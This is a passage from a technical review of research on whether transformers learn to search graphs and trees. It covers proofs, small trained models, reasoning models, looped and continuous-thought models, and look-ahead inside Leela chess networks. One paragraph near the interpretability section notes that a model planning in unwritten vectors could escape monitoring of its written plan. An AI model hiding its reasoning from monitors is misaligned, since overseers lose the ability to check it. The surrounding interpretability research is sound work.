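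The model uses two heads to write the path from root to goal. The first climbs from the goal, writing each parent it finds, while the second keeps track of the stage. When the climb reaches the root, the second head changes a marker, and the first head then reads the written path in reverse. A path of m edges takes 2m steps. These written steps replace the extra layers that Brinkmann and colleagues' model used to climb. The result extends to trees of other shapes and sizes, provided their labels come from the same set. But climbing a tree never leads to a dead end, so the model doesn't learn to recover from a wrong turn.

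*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four researchers, studies wrong turns. At each step, the model sees only the current vertex of a hidden tree and whether that vertex is an internal vertex, a wrong leaf or the goal. It then chooses either to go up to the parent or down to a particular child. The attempt ends if the model repeats a choice at the same vertex. The model receives a reward only if it reaches the goal, whereas training in the earlier paper supplied the correct output at every step.

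One head in this model lowers the scores of children the model has already tried. The other favours going up at a wrong leaf and going down at an internal vertex. Once the model has tried all the children of an internal vertex, their scores are so low that going up scores higher, even though the second head favours going down.

Training starts on trees of depth 1, which consist of a root and its k leaves. The model learns to solve these, but its success rate on trees of depth l is at most of order 1/k^(l−1), roughly the chance of walking straight down to the right group of leaves. The model can try every leaf in a group, but it doesn't reliably leave the group if the goal isn't there. A second stage, on trees of depth 2, trains only the weights that suppress children already tried. After that, the success rate is close to 1 on every tree up to a chosen maximum depth L in which each internal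 vertex has k children.

The bound on training time for this generalisation from shallow trees to deep ones grows as k^L, and the proof assumes that k and the number of labels are large. In an experiment with k = 3, Yang and colleagues trained a model for 1,000 updates on trees of depth 1 and 49,600 on trees of depth 2, then tested it on trees of up to depth 4. The results broadly agreed with the theory. Yang and colleagues also found that if some branches are more likely to contain the goal, discounting later rewards trains the model to try those branches first.

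### Small models trained on written searches

Experiments with ordinary training are less encouraging. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to continue a depth-first search, given the graph and a list of the vertices visited so far. Models with three layers could learn the task at every graph size tested, but it was still harder to learn on larger graphs.

They then varied the model's size on graphs of up to 35 vertices. Larger models learned from fewer examples, which didn't happen in the single-pass experiments. But each example takes more computation in a larger model, and the larger models needed much more computation in total.

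Saparov and colleagues also tried selection-inference, which splits each step of the search in two. The model first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child, then names one of its unvisited children. Repeating this often enough reaches the goal without requiring a strict search order. Four-layer models again had more trouble as graphs grew, and larger models didn't learn graphs of up to 45 vertices more easily. On large graphs, the models did well at selecting a vertex but poorly at naming its child. This is surprising because naming a child only requires finding an edge from a known vertex and checking that the search hasn't used it. Saparov and colleagues don't explain the difference.

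These results don't contradict the theorems. Both support the claim that a small, fixed number of layers is enough for depth-first search. They differ on how easily a model learns the search, but Ma and Sojoudi's proof starts with much of the solution in place, whereas Saparov and colleagues trained the whole network. The proof also treats each graph size separately, with constants that depend on N, so it shows that the error eventually vanishes for 16 vertices or for 1,000, but not that the two take similar amounts of training.

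The written traces also differ. Ma and Sojoudi's model writes every move back up the graph, while the traces of Saparov and colleagues list only newly visited vertices. Suppose a graph has the edges 8 → 4, 4 → 1, 8 → 3 and 3 → 6, and the search has visited 8, 4 and 1. In Saparov and colleagues' format the next token is 3, so the model has to compute in one pass that neither 1 nor 4 has an unvisited child but 8 does. Ma and Sojoudi's model would write 4, then 8, then 3, and each step depends only on the current vertex.

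Long jumps back, like long lookaheads, are rare in ordinary random graphs. A seven-layer model trained on such graphs was less reliable on long jumps, but it improved when Saparov and colleagues inserted random blanks between the visited vertices during training. They had needed to redesign the graphs to address the rarity of long lookaheads. The blanks didn't make larger graphs easier to learn, since the scaling experiments already included jumps of every length.

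### Imitating search programs

In 2024, two groups trained transformers on records of searches run by conventional programs. Lehnert and colleagues trained Searchformer on A*, an algorithm that first explores the options with the lowest sum of path length so far and estimated length remaining. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues wrote searches out as text. Saparov and colleagues group *Stream of Search* with other works in which a transformer learned to approximate a search algorithm but didn't fully match it. They note that none of these works tested whether a larger model or more training would close the gap.

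Searchformer's performance declined as its tasks became more complex. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, attribute this to its growing input, because the model reads the whole record of the search at every step. They prove that if irrelevant tokens keep accumulating, the chance of an error at each step rises towards that of guessing at random from the vocabulary. This theorem can't apply to every transformer, because one with the weights that Ma and Sojoudi constructed remains exact throughout the search. In that transformer, irrelevant tokens contribute nothing, or amounts that cancel or are too small to change the choice.

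Futuhi and Sturtevant avoid the problem by storing the record outside the model. At each step, a small transformer reads one block of this memory, writes new blocks and selects the block to read next. Its input therefore stays about the same length however long the plan becomes. Models trained from scratch this way solved over 99% of new problems in BlocksWorld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and in a puzzle about sorting pancakes by flipping part of a stack.

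These two problems require long plans but little search. The model learns a fixed procedure that never leads to a dead end, such as putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. A version with a stack as its memory is more relevant because it carried out depth-first search in mazes. In both cases, the researchers supply the algorithm and the model learns to execute its steps.

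Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, ask whether a model can choose well when it doesn't know the tree in advance. At each step, the environment shows the children of the state the model just visited and a noisy estimate of that state's value. The model can then visit any unvisited state it has seen, so a good strategy has to balance promising branches against unexplored ones. Kim and colleagues prove that a transformer with a constant number of layers can carry out several such strategies exactly, if its width grows with the number of steps and children. The proof assumes hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the best match.

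On binary trees of depth 6 with eight goal states of different value, Qwen3-8B did about as well as picking an unvisited state at random. Its "thinking" mode, which writes out reasoning before each choice, did worse than random. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on written searches improved it substantially. Small transformers trained from scratch could also imitate the search strategies, with some success on longer searches and deeper trees. Writing more text evidently doesn't help much unless the model has learned how to write out a search.

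### Reasoning models on longer searches

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. These models do far better than ordinary language models on standard graph problems. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on the hard part of NLGraph, a benchmark of random graphs. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 found a correct path in 96% of cases, against 79% for V3, the model it was built from. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 99%, against 75% for GPT-4o, an ordinary model.

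But those graphs require very little search. Rameshkumar and colleagues use a formula for the average path length in random graphs to calculate that the average lookahead is at most about 1.8. They therefore generated new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 branches at the start, with ten graphs for each combination. The model had to give a complete valid path, so it got no credit for guessing "yes".

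The reasoning models' accuracy fell abruptly once the lookahead was large enough. It also fell on long chains, where each vertex has only one possible successor, so choosing between branches can't be the only difficulty. The models may also pick the wrong edge from a long list or lose their place in the path.

The researchers turned the same graphs into logic problems written as sentences and asked models for only the next step of a proof. They report that reasoning models failed to generalise to complex problems on this task too. They also tested whether models could check real mathematical proofs, and accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs became longer.

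Writing out the steps therefore lets these models solve larger problems, but they still fail when the problems get large enough. How much this matters depends on the problems people have. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the complexity of large knowledge graphs, interaction graphs and collections of proofs, and found that most examples were within the range that reasoning models handle well, but a minority were far outside it. For example, one question about asteroids would take 177 steps through Wikidata, a public knowledge base.

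Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that the models fail on problems more complex than is typical of their training data. This agrees with the results for small transformers, but the evidence is indirect because DeepSeek and OpenAI haven't published their training data. The abrupt drop shows that these models, from 2024 and 2025, had a limit. Later models may succeed at much greater lookaheads, and the drop doesn't show whether more training would keep raising the limit.

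### How accuracy changes with the number of tokens

A longer search needs more tokens, so a model has to recognise a hard problem and write more. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe 2025 experiments by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models didn't do this. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models didn't write more reasoning for harder puzzles, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Putting the correct algorithm in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse.

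Part of that result may come from the choice of puzzles. Rameshkumar and colleagues point out that the number of moves some of them require grows exponentially, so a model may reach its output limit before the reasoning becomes too hard for it. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, moving n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or over a million for 20 disks. Path-finding avoids this objection because the work grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

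More tokens also create more chances for error. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. It then completes 90% of searches that take 100 moves, 45% of those that take 800 and 9% of those that take 2,400. In a test that doubles the lookahead each time, this could look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed. Checking and correcting its work would help a model complete longer searches, while a growing error rate, as in Futuhi and Sturtevant's account of long inputs, would make it fail sooner.

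Total accuracy can't separate these explanations. Measuring the error rate per move, and whether it rises as the trace gets longer, would show whether a model needs more reliable steps or a better way to use its trace. Steps can be very reliable when each one is simple and the input is short. For example, the stack-based version of Futuhi and Sturtevant's system can solve the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks, although it has learned the puzzle's recursive procedure and doesn't have to search for the moves.

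## Can extra computation without written steps do the searching?

A transformer that answers in one pass can run out of layers, and one that writes out its search may need thousands of tokens. Researchers have tried two ways to add sequential computation that avoid both problems. A looped transformer runs its vectors through the same layers several times, which adds depth but no parameters, and users can change the number of loops after training. A model with continuous thoughts uses the final vector from one forward pass as the next input, without first reducing it to a single token as a model that writes its steps does.

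In both cases the intermediate results stay as vectors, and a single vector can represent several branches at once. Whether trained models use this capacity to search depends heavily on how they learned the task.

### Running the same layers more often

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, asked how many loops a trained model can usefully run. (This is a different team from the one behind *Agentic Transformers*.) They used the undirected connectivity problem that Ye and colleagues studied, in which the model labels every pair of vertices as connected or not. The model is a single attention layer without an MLP, and each loop triples the distance over which it can detect a connection.

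This model was trained with three loops on graphs made of eight separate four-vertex chains, then tested with frozen weights on two separate 16-vertex chains. With six loops, it labelled every pair correctly. It missed connections when run with too few loops and predicted false connections between the two chains when run with too many.

The missed connections are simply out of reach, but the false ones come from a small bias that the model learns in training. The input is a matrix P that spreads each vertex's weight over itself and its neighbours. Higher powers of P spread the weight further, until it is even across each connected component and zero elsewhere. After t loops, the model's output is

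H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E)

where every entry of E is 1/N for a graph of N vertices, so E treats all pairs as equally connected. Training in effect sets only one number, γ. If γ were exactly 1, H_t would be P^(3^t) and extra loops would do no harm. But when training stops the model after three loops, the weight is not yet perfectly even within each chain, and moving the output slightly towards E reduces the loss from this error. Training therefore settles on a γ just below 1.

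The exponent roughly triples with each loop, so this small bias eventually keeps the model from telling which vertices are connected. For the four-vertex chains, the paper's formula for a fully trained model gives a factor of 0.9998 after three loops, 0.99 after six, 0.61 after ten and 0.22 after eleven. By then, two vertices in different 16-vertex chains score about 0.64, compared with 1 for a connected pair. The threshold is 0.5, so the model wrongly labels them as connected.

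Yang and colleagues confirmed on random graphs of 128 vertices that training with more loops leaves a smaller error and widens the range of loop counts that work. More loops also make training harder. When γ started at about 0.96, models with up to four loops converged, while those with six or eight barely improved. With six loops, the factor starts at 0.96³⁶⁴, less than one millionth, so the graph has almost no influence on the output or the weight updates.

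The algorithm is identified because the mathematics shows what the trained weights compute. However, the proof assumes symmetric starting weights and attention without a softmax, and the task doesn't require choosing a step.

Much less is known about looped language models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that their vectors often settle into a fixed cycle, in which each layer produces the same vectors on every loop. Models that settle this way behave predictably when they run for extra loops, but those loops can't extend a search once the vectors have stopped changing.

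### Feeding a vector back as the next input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced continuous thoughts in a method called Coconut. They fine-tuned GPT-2 in stages, starting with ordinary written solutions. At each later stage, they replaced one more written step with one or two continuous thoughts, until only thoughts and the answer remained. The loss depends only on the text that follows the thoughts.

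They also created ProsQA, a set of questions about directed acyclic graphs described in sentences. Each question names a start and two candidate goals, and the model has to choose the goal that can be reached from the start. The table compares accuracy on ProsQA with accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
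| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same stages, blank tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |

On ProsQA, Coconut scores almost 20 percentage points higher than a model that writes out its steps. A model trained in the same stages but without feeding vectors back does nearly as well as Coconut, so most of the gain comes from the order of training. Feeding vectors back matters more on GSM8k, although written steps still work best there.

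Hao and colleagues nevertheless argue that the model uses the thoughts to carry out a breadth-first search. To see what the thoughts contained, they made the model switch to words partway through. In one example, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one child of the start node after one thought. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a grandchild of the start node through a different child. The model had evidently not committed to the child it first ranked highest, but this doesn't show that it needed the thoughts to find the answer.

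### How one vector can hold a search frontier

A later paper worked out how such a search could operate. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, constructed a two-layer transformer in which each thought is the sum of the embeddings of all the vertices reached so far, scaled to length 1:

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over every v in V_c

V_c is the set of vertices within c steps of the start, |V_c| is the size of that set, and u_v is the embedding of vertex v. The embeddings are orthogonal, so later computations can check for each vertex separately.

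Suppose the edges are S → A, A → B, B → G, S → X, X → Y and W → H, and the model must decide whether S leads to G or H.

| Thought | Vertices in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1.00 |
| 1 | S, A, X | 0.58 |
| 2 | S, A, X, B, Y | 0.45 |
| 3 | S, A, X, B, Y, G | 0.41 |

As in Ma and Sojoudi's model, the first layer gathers both ends of each edge at one position. To produce thought 2, the second layer compares thought 1 with the starting vertex of every edge and attends to the four edges that begin at S, A or X. It adds their end vertices, A, X, B and Y, to the vector. A and X now have more weight than B and Y, so the MLP makes the weights equal and removes any small weights on other vertices. Thought 3 adds G through the edge B → G. The model then compares the two candidates with the vector, which contains G but not H.

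Each thought extends the search by one edge along every branch at once, so the model never has to backtrack. The number of thoughts is at most the length of the longest shortest path in the graph. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the best result then known for constant-depth transformers that write out their steps, which needs on the order of n² steps for n vertices. Ma and Sojoudi's later depth-first construction needs at most 2(n − 1) written steps, so the advantage is smaller than the original comparison suggests. The vector has to be wide enough to give every vertex its own direction. It records which vertices the search has reached but not the route to them.

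To see whether training finds this solution, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on ProsQA problems of three or four steps. It was nearly always right, while models with written steps scored about 75% with two layers and 83% with 12. When the Coconut model produced its second thought, it gave an average attention score of 0.71 to edges that began at a vertex already reached, and 0.03 to other edges. Its thoughts were also more similar to the embeddings of reached vertices than to those of other vertices, and most similar to those of vertices on the correct route.

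Part of this pattern may come directly from the training signal, which at stage i rewards the model for naming the i-th vertex on the route after i thoughts. Rewarding a random vertex at the right distance instead gave similar accuracy and similar vectors, so the model doesn't need to see the correct route at every stage. These measurements match the construction closely, but they are only correlations, because Zhu and colleagues did not change a thought to see whether the answer changed.

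### Do pretrained models need their thoughts?

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with the Coconut method, then removed the continuous thoughts so that the models had to answer immediately. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most 1 percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without the thoughts. When the thoughts were kept, the final answer was already the most probable vertex at the first thought, so the later thoughts mainly preserved it.

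*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the original evidence for a tree search. Hao and colleagues had found that the first thought usually favours one vertex but gives some probability to others, and they took this spread as a sign of parallel exploration. The favoured vertex turns out to be the model's final answer.

Models trained from scratch behave differently. Without its thoughts, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so removing the thoughts must do more than hide the result of a search. It probably also gives the model a kind of input that was absent from its training. Still, the intermediate thoughts assigned probability to both the correct next vertex and its wrong neighbours, as a breadth-first search would.

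Width mattered more than depth. At about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model of width 768 scored 96.0%, while a 12-layer model of width 320 scored 72.4% and hardly used its thoughts. This is consistent with a method that stores many vertices in one vector.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining works against such storage because it trains a model to commit to a single next token. They gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, weighted mixtures of token embeddings in place of its written tokens. It processed them almost exactly like the most probable token alone. One token usually had nearly all the weight in these mixtures to begin with. But even equal mixtures collapsed towards one token in the last layers of Pythia-1B, a smaller language model, and this tendency grew during pretraining.

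### A search circuit in continuous thoughts

Search-like patterns can also appear in models that never feed a vector back, so *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) includes a control that keeps Coconut's thought positions and training stages but removes the feedback. To show that the thoughts do the searching, an experiment has to change them.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained five versions of a small four-layer model from scratch on 400,000 ProsQA-style problems of three to six steps, then tested them on problems of seven to twelve. One version answers directly, one writes out the shortest proof, one receives six blank tokens, and two produce six continuous thoughts. The "bottleneck" version can use only its thoughts, not the graph, when it answers.

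Most versions did well on the shorter problems, but the two with continuous thoughts were clearly best on the longer ones. The version with written proofs was the worst. It tended to choose its first step by counting the edges at each child of the start, while the direct and blank-token versions relied on the number of edges entering each candidate. These shortcuts evidently worked well enough on the training problems.

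For the main causal test, Cheng and Zhang built pairs of graphs with opposite answers. For example, if the chains are S → A → B → G and T → X → Y → H, exchanging the ends of A → B and X → Y makes S lead to H instead of G. They then inserted a single thought from the run on one graph into the run on the other and let the model continue. In the bottleneck model, inserting an early thought changed the answer when the exchanged edges were near the start. When the edges were deeper in the graph, only later thoughts changed it. This order is expected if the model searches outwards from the start. The pattern was weaker in the other version with continuous thoughts and absent in the one with blank tokens.

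They also found that 8 of the bottleneck model's 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 MLPs) were enough to give the same answer as the full model in 90.9% of longer problems. Removing those 8 reduced agreement to 52.7%, about what guessing would produce, and keeping only 8 random components gave 55.8%. One head in the last layer finds edges by their starting vertices and retrieves the vertices where they end, and the MLP after it helps add these to the next thought. The second layer in Zhu and colleagues' construction works similarly.

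The match is approximate. Six thoughts covered up to twelve steps, so a thought must sometimes advance by more than one edge, and the model did about equally well with five or seven thoughts. This is still the best evidence that a model has learned to search in continuous thoughts, because the swaps test what the thoughts do and the pruning shows which components matter. However, the circuit comes from one small model on an artificial task.

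### Drafting the future before committing

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, trained continuous thoughts to predict the model's own output. Before it writes a token, the model feeds its final vector back several times. The first of these vectors is trained to predict the next token, the second the token after that, and so on. The vectors can attend to one another in both directions, so a later prediction can correct an earlier one. The model then writes only the first token.

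In a Sudoku, for example, one cell may allow 1 or 3 while another cell in the same row allows only 3. Drafting both cells before writing the first would show that the first must be 1.

The paper's introduction reports an improvement on 9×9 Sudoku from 15% to 35%, but its results table lists 12.5% for the baseline and 35.5% for the new method. The table below uses the detailed results for two-layer models.

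| Task | Ordinary training | Blank tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 7×7 mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The maze test had about 200 mazes, so the gain over ordinary training is only about six mazes. The Sudoku gains are more convincing. On 4×4 puzzles, a 32-layer model with ordinary training reached only 80% accuracy, so extra layers don't explain the improvement. Removing the requirement that each vector predict a particular token reduced accuracy.

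These experiments show that the method improves accuracy, but they don't establish that the model runs a search algorithm internally. Noci and colleagues show that the model's prediction for the first cell becomes more certain as it produces more vectors, which could happen whether it compares alternatives or gradually refines one guess. Adding the method to pretrained language models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters gave mixed results, and those models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead.

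### Small recursive models on puzzles

A Tiny Recursive Model is a small network that repeatedly updates a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as vectors. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026), running such a model for up to 6,400 updates raised accuracy on very hard Sudokus from 86.0% to 98.1%, but lowered it on hard mazes from 91.6% to 85.1% when the model had to choose its own final answer. Even when a program picked out any correct answer along the way, maze accuracy stayed at 91.6%, so the extra updates found no new solutions on average.

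Shi and colleagues trace such failures to attractors, states that the updates keep returning to. If a wrong answer is an attractor, running the model longer won't get it out, and adding random noise to its state often won't either. They therefore change the puzzle by inserting a tentative entry that differs from the model's own prediction. They then restart the model and check whether its new answer is consistent with that entry and the original clues. A program keeps the most promising attempts and adds further entries to them. If this fails, it restates the puzzle in an equivalent form, such as a Sudoku with all its 1s and 2s swapped.

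This raised accuracy to 99.70% on Sudoku and 99.1% on mazes, without retraining or a program to check answers. It had the highest average accuracy on five of six puzzle types and tied on the sixth. In a separate comparison on Sudoku, tentative entries alone reached 99.75% and restatements alone 98.82%, so either one produced most of the gain.

The researchers wrote an ordinary search program to do the branching here, and the network works out the consequences of each guess. Computer-assisted proofs on 4×4 Sudoku models confirm that changing the input can remove a wrong attractor. This explains why a restart can help, but not how the network solves a puzzle.

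### What unwritten steps conceal

Hao and colleagues do not intend continuous thoughts to translate back into language, and their training doesn't require a thought to preserve the written step it replaces. People can still read some of these thoughts. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that on GSM8k-Aug, a set of mathematics problems, the tokens closest to each thought reveal steps of the calculation. Looped models can be harder to read. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) cites probing work in which their intermediate states did not always form a simple chain of reasoning.

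Xu and colleagues argue that a model unable to plan within a single pass has to write out its plan, where others can monitor it. But a model that plans in continuous thoughts could avoid both the single-pass limit and the need to write out its plan. Written steps aren't a complete record either, since Cheng and Zhang cite experiments in which researchers removed or replaced parts of a written chain without harming the final answer.

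## Do chess networks look ahead inside a single pass?

The clearest search circuits so far come from small models trained for research. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine, lets researchers look for search in a network trained to win games. The engine pairs this network with a separate search program. With that program switched off, the network has to choose a move in one forward pass, so any look-ahead must happen inside its layers.

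The Leela network discussed here is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 100 million parameters. Each of the board's 64 squares has its own position in the sequence, and there is no causal mask. After the last layer, the policy head computes each move's logit from the vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). A separate value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

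In normal play, the engine also runs Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. From each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the probability that the policy head gives the move. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move, and c is a weight that grows slowly. The search therefore starts with moves the policy favours and shifts towards those with high average evaluations. The engine plays the move that the search has tried most often.

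Training teaches the policy head to predict each move's share of the search's visits. This rewards a network for reaching the search's conclusion in one pass, whether or not it searches internally.

### Patching the squares of future moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy without the external search. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information at h4 should affect its choice.

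They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a record of the best line. They kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

- Leela's network gives at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in the line.
- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gives none of those moves more than 10%.
- The weaker network gives at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so the line is nearly forced.

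About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. For each one, Jenner and colleagues looked for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that made the winning move bad according to Leela's network but barely affected the weaker network's output. They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

In layer 10, replacing the activation at the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's target, no square had a comparable effect. The largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. The altered square mattered most in early layers and the first move's target in late ones, so in the example, information about the altered square seems to pass through h4 on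 its way to g6.

### Heads that connect future moves to the present

One attention head, L12H12, appears to carry out the last part of that information transfer. In many puzzles, the first move's target square attends strongly to the third move's target; for example, g6 would attend to h4. Zeroing this one attention weight lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

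Other heads attend along the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads could compute what a piece would do after a future move, such as which squares a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would land there. In 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

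The third line of evidence is a probe that identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy from the first move's target square and the network's activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. By itself, this could mean that the activations mark h4 as a tactically important square. The piece-head experiment is harder to explain that way, because the rook is not on h4 yet and the effect depends on how rooks move.

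### What the choice of puzzles leaves open

Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely, so their results show that it can occur, not how often, and they don't claim that it occurs in every position. The weaker network's failure on a puzzle also doesn't prove that the puzzle requires look-ahead, because the stronger network is about 280 times larger and could also recognise more patterns.

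The filters also increased the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original dataset. The effects are weaker in the other 17%, where the special weight in L12H12 matters less than the head's other weights combined.

The probe's accuracy also depends on the selection. When the opponent has several good replies, the best third move may depend on which one they choose, and then no probe could reliably predict it from the current board.

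Search also has to deal with branches, so looking ahead along one line isn't enough to count as search. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares lines. They also found no comparable effect from the target square of the opponent's reply, although a conventional chess search has to consider replies. They suggest the replies may have been too obvious to matter in these puzzles. It's also possible that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

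### Seven moves ahead and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, using the same network. Probes identified the target square of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, more often than in a random network, but with low accuracy. Cruz describes this move as near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

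Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in some puzzles and almost none in others, depending largely on which moves shared a target square. The effect was strong when a move followed two others that shared a target square, as in a sacrifice and recapture, and itself landed on a different square. It was weak when the move landed on the same square as the opponent's previous move. The same pattern appeared at different points in a line, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each number of moves ahead.

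But that mechanism doesn't explain every position. L12H12 was most important when the first two moves went to the same square and the third went elsewhere, and it mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect. In those puzzles, the network may spread the computation over many heads, or it may not look ahead.

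Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, which begin lines A and B and each have a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's target in line B often made the network more likely to choose the first move of line A, and vice versa. This is what should happen if the later part of each line affects the choice between them. But the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so lowering the score of one first move raises the probability of the other. The network could therefore evaluate each line separately, with the two compared only when scores are converted to probabilities. Where both lines had the pattern that L12H12 responds to, the head carried information back within each line and not between them, which fits this account.

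Neither study identifies an algorithm as specific as those proposed for graph-search circuits, and Cruz acknowledges that the behaviour could still be sophisticated pattern matching. The clearest comparison outside transformers is with recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked places. Researchers have found planning circuits in these networks and shown that the circuits affect their moves. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) describe channels that store a path and kernels that extend it. Nobody has identified an equivalent step in Leela. The evidence there shows that future moves matter, but not how the network generates them.

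### When the network loses the right move

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved, so their experiments show look-ahead only alongside correct answers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies puzzles in which the correct move appears in the middle of the network and then disappears.

They read a move from each layer with a version of the logit lens, a method that passes intermediate activations to a network's output head. To read layer 10, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept those layers' normalisation steps. Playing strength rose unevenly with depth. In their tournament, the policy read from layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993, layer 11 reached 1117, the second-to-last layer 1670, and the full network 2268. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a lead of 400 points corresponds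 to odds of about ten to one.)

The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues' figures imply that in about 450 of its failures, or roughly 40%, it had found the solution at an earlier layer and then lost it. They call these forgotten puzzles. Among harder puzzles, selected much as Jenner and colleagues selected theirs, they found 8,648 forgotten and 23,601 solved. Several other Leela networks also lost solutions in this way.

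Two findings suggest that the network does not reach the correct move in forgotten puzzles mainly by luck, although this will sometimes happen because its top-ranked move changes from layer to layer. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last attention step, and only the final MLP displaced it. Forgotten puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker than in solved puzzles. The third move's target square had an unusually large effect, the same weight in L12H12 mattered, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

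In the harder set, 87.3% of forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network instead chose a quiet move, one without a check or capture. Yet in 97.0% of cases, its value head rated the position after the correct move better than the position after the chosen move.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the errors came from a learned prior, a general preference for safe moves that usually helps but is wrong in these positions. They measured how each layer's favoured moves changed quantities such as king safety and threats, using evaluation formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. Later layers put more weight on safety. To test whether this preference caused the errors, they reduced the weight on avoiding the opponent's threats by adding a vector to the second-to-last layer's activations. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6%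 to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. In the harder set, it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions.

The improvement shows that a shift towards riskier moves is often enough to restore the answer. It is less clear that the shift removes the specific obstacle, because with the same vector the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Many puzzle solutions are aggressive, so a general push towards aggression should help even where there was no solution to recover. Random vectors helped much less, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect.

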